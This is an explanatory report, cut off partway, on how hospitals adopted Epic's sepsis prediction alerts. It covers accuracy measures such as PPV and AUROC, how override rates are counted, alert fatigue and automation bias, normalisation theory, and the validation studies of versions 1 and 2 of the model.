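# How vendor AI alerts become routine in hospitals, and what happens to clinicians' readiness to override them

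## Background: sepsis alerts, early-warning scores and what counts as an override

Many hospitals run software that uses data in a patient's electronic record to estimate the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening complication of infection) or of deterioration from any cause. When the estimate reaches a set level, the software alerts a nurse or doctor. The tool often comes from the company that supplies the record system. Epic Systems, one of the largest of these vendors, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 and a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's own count in August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals ran version 2 and more than 100 organisations still ran version 1.

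A clinician overrides an alert by seeing it and deciding not to do what it suggests. Once alerts are part of the working day, staff can stop judging them and instead close them out of habit, or follow them (and trust their absence) without checking the patient.

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a man of 70 is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At 2:00 pm a nurse charts a pulse of 112 and a temperature of 38.2 °C, and the laboratory reports a raised white cell count. The model uses these entries to score his risk of sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) describe how version 2 does this in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Every 15 minutes the model computes a new score for each patient, from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of sepsis. The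 model raises an alert when the score is at or above a threshold that the health system chooses. Suppose the threshold here is 25. At 2:15 pm the man's score rises from 19 to 31, and an alert appears.

Who sees the alert, and how, depends on the hospital. An interruptive alert covers the screen and stops work on the record until someone answers or closes it. *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with five resident doctors and five nurses at a Chicago hospital system that used version 1. The clinicians liked having the data in one place, with colour coding, and being able to order laboratory tests directly. But the alert did not make clear why it had fired, it offered too few responses, and they could not reopen it after closing it.

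The nurse in the example may call the surgeon, who examines the man, suspects a bowel leak and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. She may instead decline the alert because she knows that the surgeon saw him an hour ago and put his fast pulse down to pain. Or she may click the message away because she is busy with another patient who has just fallen. Many hospitals then apply a silencing period, a set time in which the same patient triggers no further alert. If it lasts eight hours, as Wong's and Tuttle's teams both simulated, the ward will get no second alert about this man before 10:15 p.m., whatever happens to his score.

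### Why sepsis is urgent and hard to recognise

The international treatment guidelines, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), define sepsis as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection, following a 2016 consensus known as Sepsis-3. Clinicians and researchers measure organ dysfunction with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which grades the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, nervous system and kidneys (*Development Process of a Clinical Decision Support System for Empiric Antibiotic Therapies*). A rise of at least two points following an infection meets the definition.

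WHO's *Sepsis* (2024) estimates that there are 48.9 million sepsis cases and 11 million sepsis deaths worldwide each year, a fifth of all deaths. Prescott and colleagues put the deaths at about 13 million. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports an estimated 1.7 million adult hospitalisations for sepsis a year in the United States and cites a 4% rise in mortality with each hour's delay in treatment.

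That last figure is an association, and the case for rapid treatment is less settled than the figure suggests. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's summary, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines*, recommends antimicrobial drugs ideally within one hour for patients with shock and for those whose sepsis is probable or definite, but rates the evidence for this as very low certainty. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, it suggests a rapid investigation first, then drugs within three hours if the concern persists. If infection is unlikely and there is no shock, it suggests deferring the drugs and monitoring the patient closely. So if the surgeon examines the man on the ward, finds infection unlikely and holds off on the drugs, he is following the guidelines whether or not there was an alert.

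Recognizing sepsis is the harder part. Prescott and colleagues call the diagnosis straightforward when the infection is obvious and has plainly caused the organ trouble, and difficult when the infection is unconfirmed and something else could explain the failing organ. Blood cultures come back positive in only about 10–20% of patients with sepsis, and the guidelines warn against ruling sepsis in or out on any single test. *Sepsis Definitions* quotes Singer and colleagues, who wrote the 2016 definition, as conceding that no simple clinical, imaging or laboratory feature uniquely identifies a septic patient. An alert therefore arrives while the diagnosis is uncertain, and often nobody at the bedside can tell whether it was right.

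Hospitals screened for sepsis before they had machine-learning models, and many still use simpler tools. An early-warning score is a number that estimates a patient's risk of deterioration from vital signs and other data. Common examples are the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) and its revision, NEWS2. Prescott and colleagues strongly recommend either of them, or one of two similar tools, over a cruder three-item check called qSOFA, though they acknowledge that no screening tool has both high sensitivity and high specificity. Early-warning scores are meant to catch deterioration from a variety of causes, so an alert that is a false alarm for sepsis may still correctly identify a deteriorating patient, such as one who is bleeding internally.

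Trial evidence suggests that alerts of this broad kind can help. Prescott and colleagues cite a randomised trial of 60,055 patients in which hospitals introduced an electronic alert based on qSOFA, along with staff education and feedback. Deaths in hospital within 90 days fell by about 15% in relative terms, among patients both with and without sepsis. The trial tested the whole package, so the alert's own contribution is unknown. The guidelines make no recommendation on screening with artificial intelligence and call for comparative studies.

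### How to read the accuracy figures

A hypothetical set of 1,000 hospital stays illustrates the usual measures. Sepsis occurs in 33 of them (3.3%, the share that both Wong's and Tuttle's teams found). A model flags 20 of those 33 stays and 97 of the other 967.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 20 of 33, or 61%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 870 of 967, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have or develop the condition, here 20 of 117, or 17%. The number needed to evaluate is how many alerts staff must assess to find one true case, which is 1/PPV, or about six. Tuttle and colleagues also report false alerts per true alert, which is (1 − PPV)/PPV, or about five here.

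Even with a specificity of 90%, five out of six alerts are false because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by nearly thirty to one. If the number of septic patients doubled to 66 and the model stayed the same, PPV would rise to about 30%. The same effect occurs in practice. In a comparison of 221,429 ambulance records that Prescott and colleagues cite, NEWS2 had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 82%, but only 6.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

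The fifth measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. AUROC is calculated without an alert threshold, so a hospital cannot tell from it how many alerts its wards will get. The review *Transforming sepsis management* therefore recommends reporting sensitivity and PPV at the thresholds that hospitals would use.

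The figures also depend a good deal on what the analyst counts. An analyst can count patients, checking whether the score ever crossed the threshold before sepsis began, or count predictions, treating each score as a separate forecast about the next few hours. Tuttle and colleagues did both on the same hospital stays and got a PPV of 14.5% by patient and about 4% by prediction. They argue, fairly, that clinicians face alerts prediction by prediction, but the result then depends on how far ahead the analyst looks. At the University of Michigan, one of the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the number needed to evaluate was 69 with a four-hour window and 8 with a window covering the rest of the stay.

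### Four responses and one "override rate"

Clinicians can do four things with an alert, though studies often group them together. They can confirm it by agreeing and starting what it suggests, override it and give a reason, close it without a reason, or leave it unopened until it no longer matters. The last two are non-responses, meaning that the clinician records no judgement. A non-response is not the same as an override, even if no treatment follows in either case.

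Suppose staff receive 100 alerts. They confirm 20, override 15 with a reason, close 40 without one and never open 25. The override rate is 15% if only overrides with a reason count, or 20% if unopened alerts are also left out of the total. It is 55% of all alerts if those closed without a reason count as overrides, and 80% if unopened alerts do too.

| What the analyst counts as an override | Out of | Rate |
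|---|---|---|
| Overrides with a reason | all 100 alerts | 15% |
| Overrides with a reason | the 35 alerts with a recorded judgement | 43% |
| Every opened alert that staff did not confirm | the 75 opened alerts | 73% |
| Every alert that staff did not confirm | all 100 alerts | 80% |

Repeated alerts make the figure even harder to interpret. If one patient triggers five alerts and the doctor starts treatment after the first, she may well close the other four. The log then records 80% of the alerts as dismissed, even though the patient got prompt care.

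The clicks are also poor evidence of what the clinician was thinking. Owoyemi and colleagues asked their ten interviewees why they dismissed alerts. The reasons were that an alert conflicted with their own assessment, concerned a patient already being evaluated for sepsis, interrupted urgent care, or reached someone outside the team mainly responsible for the patient. Only the first two are clinical judgements about the alert, but where the screen offers few responses, all four can end in the same click. A confirmation doesn't prove that a doctor considered the alert either, because she can accept one as inattentively as she can close it.

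A high override rate may be exactly what a hospital should want. In the example with 1,000 stays, the model flagged 117 patients and 97 of them did not have sepsis. If the alert suggests starting treatment, a doctor with perfect foresight would override 83% of the time. Colleagues who overrode only a tenth of those alerts would be treating at least 85 people for a disease they did not have. (If the alert suggests only an assessment, a doctor who examines the patient and stops there has followed it, which is one more reason to ask what a study counted.)

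Because no doctor has perfect foresight, the better measure is the appropriate override, meaning one that reviewers later judge clinically right. This measure takes more work, and it still depends on how sepsis is defined, which is difficult. Wong and colleagues counted patients as septic only if they had organ dysfunction and clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If a doctor overrides an alert and never treats a patient who has sepsis, the case isn't counted and the override looks correct. An alert can also cause the opposite bias by prompting the cultures and antibiotics that help classify a patient as septic, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems and are somewhat reassured that sepsis rates at their sites did not change when version 2 arrived. But version 1 had already been sending alerts there, so the comparison cannot show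 which patients would have been classified as septic without any alerts.

### Two senses of normalisation

Carl May and Tracy Finch, British researchers who study how health services take up new practices, gave the word "normalisation" its neutral sense. Their normalisation process theory, set out in 2009, describes how people make a new practice or technology an unremarked part of routine work. This takes continuing effort, because people have to make sense of the practice, commit to it, carry out the tasks it brings and judge whether it is worth the trouble. A sepsis alert has become normal in this sense when everyone on the ward knows who answers it and nobody thinks to mention it. This is not a failing, since a good tool has to become routine before it can do much good, but a bad tool can become just as routine.

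The American sociologist Diane Vaughan used "normalisation of deviance" to describe how people come to treat a known fault as acceptable because nothing has visibly gone wrong. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines how NASA and its contractor came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 although they knew that hot gas was damaging the seals in its booster rockets. Earlier flights had returned safely with damaged seals, and with each one engineers and managers came to consider more damage acceptable. A hospital example would be ward staff who know their sepsis alert misses a certain kind of patient but accept this because nobody has yet traced a death to the gap. Growing used to alerts does not by itself show normalisation of deviance, which requires a fault that staff know about.

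### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Alert fatigue is a decline in clinicians' response to alerts because there are too many or they are too often irrelevant. A doctor who examines forty patients and rejects forty false alerts does not have alert fatigue, because she is still checking each one. The Chicago interviews offer some tentative evidence of fatigue. All five clinicians who saw the alert once a day or less viewed it positively, compared with one of the five who saw it several times a day. But these are the opinions of only ten people, and frequent users may know the tool's faults better.

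Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking, leads to an unexamined response from the opposite direction. A doctor makes a commission error by giving the man on the surgical ward antibiotics because the alert fired, when an examination would have pointed to pain. Failing to act on a sick patient because no alert has fired is an omission error. The absence of an alert can be quite uninformative. Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, and at the University of Michigan 30% of the stays with sepsis met the definition during that gap.

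*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, calls the alternative calibrated reliance, in which the clinician forms a view first, treats the AI's output as one piece of evidence and looks into any disagreement. In uncalibrated reliance, the output anchors the clinician's view, and she settles disagreements by deferring to it. Sánchez presents these as ends of a continuum, not as observed types of doctor, and rates the evidence that reliance harms performance as coming from single studies or studies with limited designs. A clinician's reliance can also vary from patient to patient. On the same shift, a nurse may click away alerts about patients she knows well and take the lack of an alert about a new arrival as a sign that he is fine.

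## How a vendor's model becomes part of ordinary hospital work

A nurse on a surgical ward gets alerts from a model that scores her patients. Other people in the hospital decided to switch it on, perhaps years earlier, and chose which data it would read and who would answer its alerts. By the time an alert reaches her, most of those decisions look like fixed features of the record system.

### From installation to routine

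The model comes with the record system, but staff still have to connect it to the hospital's own data. One hospital may chart oxygen therapy in a nursing flowsheet and another in a respiratory therapist's form, so someone must match each model input to a local field, a step engineers call mapping.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes how Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based system of nine hospitals, prepared version 2 of the Epic model. Epic fixed the model's structure, inputs and training settings. Hospital staff mapped the inputs and trained the model on about 250,000 patient encounters from the first five months of 2023. From March to August 2024 they ran it silently, scoring every adult patient and storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. The hospitals had not yet decided whether to use the model.

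Even a careful set-up like this one contains small choices that nobody on a ward is likely to hear about. For instance, when the record had no entry for oxygen, the software filled in "room air". If a mapping mistake hid the oxygen data, a patient on oxygen could look healthier than he was.

Version 1 left hospitals less to adjust because its weights were fixed. When University of Michigan researchers published an unfavourable validation of it in 2021, Epic objected that they had skipped the "required fine tuning" that should precede deployment (MedCity News, 2021). With fixed weights, that tuning must have mostly meant choosing a threshold and a workflow. The objection is partly fair, but it implies that the model's performance depends on work each customer has to do.

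A hospital can also skip the silent run and go live immediately. It then measures the alert's performance while clinicians are already acting on it. This makes the measurement less reliable, because alerts can affect which patients count as septic.

Someone must also write a policy on who responds to the alert, which can go to the treating doctor, the bedside nurse, or a team elsewhere in the building that checks the record first. Wong and colleagues recommend having people sort the alerts, for example through screening by a nurse or a team huddle, because a silencing period reduces the number of alerts without making them more accurate. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, some hospitals told the health news site STAT in 2021 that patients had benefited once staff refined Epic's model, but that refining it took at least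 a year.

### Why so many hospitals adopted one

In a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from the company that supplied their record system, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025). For 24%, that company was the only source, as Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports. Paige Nong and colleagues published this analysis of the survey in the journal *Health Affairs* in January 2025. The University of Minnesota, where Nong works, reports that 2,425 hospitals responded.

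In *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) combined the 2023 and 2024 rounds of the survey, adjusted for hospitals that had not replied, and estimated adoption at about 75%. Neither analysis counts sepsis alerts. Nong's team found that 92% of the hospitals with models used them to predict inpatient risks, but that category includes falls as well as sepsis.

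Wong and colleagues attribute the spread of automated sepsis tools to the international guidelines, which strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis. The guidelines do not recommend a particular product, so a hospital that switches on its vendor's model can correctly say that it is following them.

In the United States, a government quality measure called SEP-1, the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle, adds pressure. It comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the main public insurance programmes. Hospitals report whether patients with severe sepsis received specified tests and treatments, including blood cultures and antibiotics, within fixed times. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) cites a national figure of only 49% of patients receiving the appropriate care. SEP-1 does not require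 a prediction model, but it gives managers whose hospitals keep missing the deadlines a reason to want one.

The model matches the measure only loosely, though. Mass General Brigham's hospitals trained version 2 on the Sepsis-3 definition, which 2.9% of encounters met, while only 1.2% met a computable form of the SEP-1 definition. A hospital that adopts the model to improve its SEP-1 results is therefore using a model trained to find a larger and somewhat different group of patients.

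Convenience probably drove adoption as much as guidelines or quality measures did. Healthcare Innovation reported in 2021 that few hospitals had taken up the many sepsis models built by researchers, and that record vendors had instead supplied models inside the software clinicians already used all day. At that time, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's record software. Huang and colleagues found that 92% of hospitals with a leading record vendor had adopted machine learning, compared with 57% of other hospitals. After they adjusted for size, ownership, location and membership of a larger system, the difference was about 21 percentage points. Bundling models with record software would produce this difference, but hospitals with stronger technical staff may also be more likely to choose the leading vendors.

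In July 2021 STAT reported that Epic had also paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms. According to Becker's Hospital Review, hospitals could receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year through an "honor roll" programme, which Epic launched in 2017, if they started using its predictive algorithms and made other technical upgrades. Epic replied that it charges nothing for the sepsis model, that the programme is voluntary, and that a hospital can qualify with another company's sepsis model or one of its own. Becker's does not mention Epic denying the payments.

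That reply only slightly weakens the suggestion that Epic was buying users for its own model. A hospital that needs a sepsis model to qualify and already has a free one in its record system has little reason to look elsewhere. Epic had not published the programme's criteria, as the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen complained to STAT, so it is unclear whether the programme also rewarded hospitals for checking that the model worked.

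### The nurses behind Duke's Sepsis Watch

Getting staff to use a model takes work beyond switching it on, and most of that work never appears in an alert log. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, which built its own model, Sepsis Watch, is an unusually detailed example. Duke spent years planning the launch, so its experience is probably more favourable than that of a hospital using a vendor's product with little preparation. Sandhu's team interviewed eight nurses and seven emergency doctors there in early 2019, starting four months after the programme began. Four of the 15 had helped to develop it, which may have made their accounts more positive.

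Every hour, Sepsis Watch estimates how likely each patient in the emergency department is to develop sepsis within four hours. A web application shows every patient as a coloured card: black for those who already meet the criteria for sepsis, and red, orange or yellow for high, medium or low risk. A nurse from the rapid response team, which normally goes to patients who are deteriorating, watches the cards from another part of the hospital. When a card is black or red, she reads the patient's chart and calls the senior emergency doctor. If the doctor agrees that sepsis is likely, she tracks the tests and treatments until they are complete.

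The nurses' formal task was to pass on a message, but they also had to work out how to persuade busy doctors, whom they often didn't know, to take the call. They grouped patients from the same area into one call and avoided ringing just before a shift change. Some began by asking whether it was a good time, and some mentioned a detail from the chart to show that they had looked at the case. In the early weeks they also had to calm doctors who feared a malpractice suit if they declined to treat someone who later turned out to have sepsis. When doctors asked why the model had flagged a patient, the nurses could not answer because the application gave no reasons.

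The doctors said that a call from a person got their attention in a way that alerts in the record did not, and that they were more likely to ignore the alerts. But one doctor described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow". Another had noticed that a call reliably came about an hour after ordering blood cultures, which meant that the model was reacting to a suspicion the doctor already had.

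The arrangement also had drawbacks. Nurses who felt uneasy about a flagged patient with a nearly empty chart sometimes waited for more results before calling, losing some of the time that early prediction was meant to gain. One nurse never argued with a doctor who was not worried about sepsis, reasoning that the doctor knew the patient and the nurse was looking at a screen. That division of labour is reasonable, but it meant that the nurse's main role was to filter out poor alerts, and a doctor who wrongly dismissed a good one might meet little resistance.

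Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the same programme and called this kind of labour "repair work" in *Repairing Innovation* (2020). A new tool disrupts the way people work together, and someone has to fix the problems that result. A hospital that installed the same software without the nurses would have a different system, even if its accuracy figures were identical.

### Four kinds of work, and the one most easily dropped

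In *Using computer decision support systems in NHS emergency and urgent care*, Pope, Halford and colleagues (2013) describe earlier research on introducing technology into hospitals as a record of delays, compromises and failures. They used normalisation process theory to study one decision-support system in three British settings, and the theory's four parts also fit the events at Duke.

- **Coherence** is making sense of the tool. Some Duke doctors saw no reason to treat a flagged patient whose vital signs were stable, and a nurse complained that they had missed the point, which was to act before the signs became unstable.
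- **Cognitive participation** is buying in. The nurses took pride in their new role. The emergency doctors tended to think that the tool would be more use to trainees, or to hospitals with a poor record on sepsis.
- **Collective action** is the work itself, here the chart checks, the calls and the follow-up.
- **Reflexive monitoring** is keeping the tool under review and adapting it as circumstances change, in the definition given by *What helped and hindered implementation of an intervention package to reduce smoking*, which applies the theory to maternity care. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring nurses to call doctors who had clearly ruled out sepsis or already begun treatment.

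*Normalisation process theory*, a guide to using the framework, stresses that the four kinds of work do not happen in sequence, so monitoring should not wait until the others are finished. Yet monitoring is the easiest to drop. If nobody understands or answers an alert, the failure shows within days, whereas an alert that nobody reviews keeps firing as before. Monitoring is more likely to be neglected once an alert has become routine, because the guide says a fully normalised practice "disappears" from view, and people seldom audit what they have stopped noticing. The guide's example of a bad practice that became normal is the overprescription of antibiotics.

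The hospital surveys support this, with some qualifications. Nong's team found that among hospitals with predictive models, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. About a quarter of all the hospitals surveyed were using models without a local accuracy check. These checks were more common at hospitals that had built their own models. In a release quoted by Fierce Healthcare, Nong said that hospitals with fewer resources were buying "off the shelf" models that the developers might have designed for quite different patients. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists her team's explanations for the missing checks, including cost, a shortage of technical skill, no financial reward and a belief that nobody requires them.

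Huang and colleagues found that 70.7% of hospitals with machine learning in the 2024 survey had checked accuracy for all or most of their models, up from 62.6% a year before. Only 58.1% reported evaluating or monitoring models after they went live. That figure apparently also covers only hospitals that did so for all or most models, so including those that monitor just a few would raise it. The answers were voluntary and typically came from a chief information officer, and a "yes" could mean anything from a continuous audit to a single spreadsheet. The share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models, which makes the models harder to review, also rose from 1.0% to 16.8%. A rise that steep in one year may partly reflect a change in who answered or how.

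Hospitals need to keep checking a model after launch, because their patients can change even if the model doesn't. Sepsis alerts rose sharply across 24 US hospitals at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Karandeep Singh, who co-led the Michigan validation, said that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts, and that hospitals need people whose job is to step in when the volume climbs.

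### Version 1, four years after its poor validation

The Michigan study, published in June 2021, found that version 1 of Epic's sepsis model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time. Epic released version 2 in November 2022, but hospitals were slow to switch. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still running version 1 and 95 were running version 2, compared with Epic's count of 125 and 78 three months earlier.

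The University of Michigan's hospital was still using version 1 for its alerts more than three years after the university's own researchers published the model's faults. All four systems in the 2026 validation used version 1 until they switched to version 2, and Michigan's data on version 2 begin in November 2024.

When the four systems did switch models, they left the rest of the alert workflow unchanged. The routine was tied to the alert, so the model behind it could be replaced. This made the change easy for staff, but it also meant that wards could keep working the same way whether the model was good or bad.

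Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side, to see how each performed without alerts influencing clinicians, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for clinical care. Mass General Brigham could run version 2 silently because nobody there relied on its scores yet. Once staff rely on an alert to screen patients, switching it off to test whether it helps starts to seem reckless, even if nobody has shown that it does. The best time for a silent test is before launch, because it may be hard to run one later.

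This partly fits the pattern of normalisation of deviance. The fault was public from 2021, and employees of several major health systems told STAT that the model routinely failed to identify sepsis in advance and often raised false alarms. The harm is also hard to see, because a patient whose sepsis the model misses looks much like any other patient whose sepsis clinicians recognised late.

But Vaughan's idea requires people to know about a fault and come to accept it, and much of what the surveys describe looks more like not knowing. A hospital that has never checked its model locally may not know how often it fails. Others may know but have practical reasons to wait, since version 2 needs mapping and local training, or may have compensated by having nurses screen the alerts. At Michigan, researchers knew about the fault, kept measuring it, and helped to evaluate the replacement. There is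 also no evidence that any hospital came to tolerate steadily worse performance, as NASA did with its damaged seals. Vaughan's idea may fit some of the hundred-odd organisations, but inertia and missing checks are the better-supported explanation for the group as a whole.

There is also a reasonable case that keeping a weak alert was the right decision. It should be compared with what staff would do without it, and some alternatives were worse. Researchers at the University of Colorado's health system reported in a preprint, which Epic cited in its defence, that the model was more accurate than the early-warning score they were already using. Even in the Michigan study, version 1 flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, so the alert did some good if prompt treatment helped a fraction of them.

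However, version 1 flagged about 18% of some 38,000 hospital stays, so staff would have had to assess roughly 38 flagged stays for each of those 183 patients. A flag also helps only if someone acts on it.

Epic's evidence of benefit is hard to weigh. Epic (2021) publicised an independent study that linked its warning system to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. The company also told reporters that sepsis deaths had fallen at hospitals using the model, but for one of these, Prisma Health in South Carolina, one news report that summer gave a reduction of 22% and another gave 4%. Both figures would be correct if, for example, the death rate had fallen from 18% to 14%, which is a drop of four percentage points, or 22% in relative terms, but neither report specifies which kind of reduction it means. A fall in deaths after a hospital introduces an alert may also be due as much to the accompanying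 training and attention as to the alert itself.

The argument that a weak alert is better than none was a reasonable defence of version 1 in 2021, but it was a poor reason to keep version 1 in 2025, when hospitals could use version 2 instead. Version 2 performed better at all four health systems and at every threshold that Wong and colleagues examined. All four systems had first tuned it on their own patients, so the results don't show how well it works without tuning. A hospital with no staff to do the tuning may therefore have had a real reason to hesitate to switch, though it would also be the least able to tell how well version 1 was working.

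## What the alerts detect and how often they are wrong

Researchers have tested the two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model on more than 500,000 hospital encounters. Version 2 ranks patients by risk much better than version 1. But at the thresholds researchers have examined most closely, the large majority of its alerts are still for patients who do not develop sepsis.

### Version 1 at Michigan, and Epic's objection

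*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covers 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 of those with sepsis, or 67%. Its AUROC was 0.63.

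The model flagged 6,971 patients, of whom 843 (calculated by subtraction) had sepsis, a PPV of 12%. A flagged patient was less than twice as likely to have sepsis as a patient picked at random. Clinicians had given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843, so more than three-quarters of the correct alerts were for patients who were getting prompt treatment anyway.

Epic's own information sheet had given an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to identify cases and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, said that Epic had in effect built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. An alert has little to offer a doctor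 who has already recognised the sepsis, though Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own definition.

Epic disputed the study. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. It said ward doctors and nurses should have a higher threshold and fewer false alarms.

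This objection is weak. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michigan's hospital operations committee chose a threshold of 6 for its real alerts, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A much higher threshold would certainly have made alerts more reliable. CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019) cites an Epic report that gave a PPV of 16% at a threshold of 4 and 50% at 40. But raising the threshold can only increase the number of missed cases, and at 6 the model was already missing two-thirds of them. The AUROC also doesn't depend on the threshold.

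Epic's better argument, which it gave to TechTarget, was that clinicians recognise many septic patients by themselves, and that the model is meant to find the harder cases early, up to four hours before clinicians do. Four hours is the best case, but this is the right claim to make for such a tool. Kamran's team tested it three years later.

Wong and colleagues list several studies besides Michigan's in which version 1 performed poorly. One of them, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), tested it in two county emergency departments. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine networked hospitals, in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis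 is harder to tell apart from other conditions in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful where patients are less ill. If so, they may be less useful at large referral hospitals, which have the most sepsis to catch.

### Version 2 in four health systems

The 2026 validation covered 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Cleveland. To compare the sites fairly, Wong and colleagues set each site's alert threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the patients with sepsis before they met the definition.

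| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases per 1,000 encounters | 41 | 64 | 35 | 18 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which sensitivity is 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Alerts per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

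Version 1, running silently on the same patients, had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs from 7% to 14%, so at equal sensitivity version 2 roughly doubled the share of alerts that were right. This comparison is fairer than one with the 2021 study, which covered only admitted patients and defined sepsis differently. Michigan's PPV was 12% in that study and 13% in the new one, but version 2 caught 60% of the septic patients in a group where 4% had sepsis, while version 1 had caught only a third in a group where 7% had it.

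Michigan's figures also show how false alerts come to outnumber correct ones. Of 1,000 encounters, 41 involve sepsis, and the model flags 60% of those, or about 25. With a specificity of 83%, it also wrongly flags 17% of the other 959, or about 163. Staff therefore see about 188 flagged patients, of whom 25 have or develop sepsis, which is a PPV of 13%.

The sensitivity of 60% is generous because it leaves out patients who met the sepsis definition in the first hour, before the model had a blood count. At Michigan, about 59 of every 1,000 encounters involved sepsis, and the researchers excluded 18 of those for this reason. If those 18 count as missed, the model warned of 25 of the 59 cases, or 42%. The excluded share was smaller elsewhere, from 10% of septic patients at Emory to 20% at MetroHealth.

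### Why a better AUROC leaves most alerts false

MetroHealth had the best AUROC and the best specificity of the four systems, yet its alerts were right less often than Oregon's. The reason is that Oregon had more than three times as much sepsis. The ratio of true to false alerts depends on two things, which multiply:

true alerts ÷ false alerts = (patients with sepsis ÷ patients without) × (sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity))

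The first bracket is the ratio of patients with sepsis to patients without it. The second, which describes the model, is about 3.5 (0.60 ÷ 0.17) at Michigan, 5 at Oregon and 15 at MetroHealth. Oregon had about one patient with sepsis for every 15 without, so multiplying by 5 gives one true alert for every three false ones. MetroHealth had one for every 55, so even multiplying by 15 gives nearly four false alerts for each true one.

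AUROC does not reflect this because it is based on comparing one septic patient with one non-septic patient at a time, regardless of how many of each there are. An AUROC of 0.92 means that, on average, 8% of patients without sepsis score higher than a given patient with it. At MetroHealth, where about 18 of every 1,000 encounters involve sepsis, that 8% is about 79 patients. The same calculation gives 173 patients at Michigan.

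For half of Michigan's alerts to be right at the same sensitivity, the model could wrongly flag only 25 of the 959 patients without sepsis, which requires a specificity of 97.4%. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work that suggested a PPV of 60% as a reasonable balance between alert fatigue and better decisions. Reaching that PPV would require a specificity of 98.3%. Of the four systems, only MetroHealth came close to either specificity, and it has so little sepsis that it would need an even higher one.

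A low PPV is tolerable if responding to an alert takes little effort and does little harm. Researchers at Mass General Brigham tested this with a decision curve analysis, which weighs the benefit of true alerts against the harm of false ones. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that version 2 gave a net benefit only where false alarms did little harm. A two-minute look at the patient would probably meet that condition, but starting antibiotics based on the score would not. No alert threshold raised the PPV above 50%.

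### The same model with other patients and other definitions

The Mass General Brigham study also shows how much the AUROC depends on who is in the sample. It was 0.89 across all 198,494 encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. The full sample included everyone who came to the emergency department, and 68% of them went home without admission. Hardly any of those patients had sepsis, and most were easy to tell apart from people who did.

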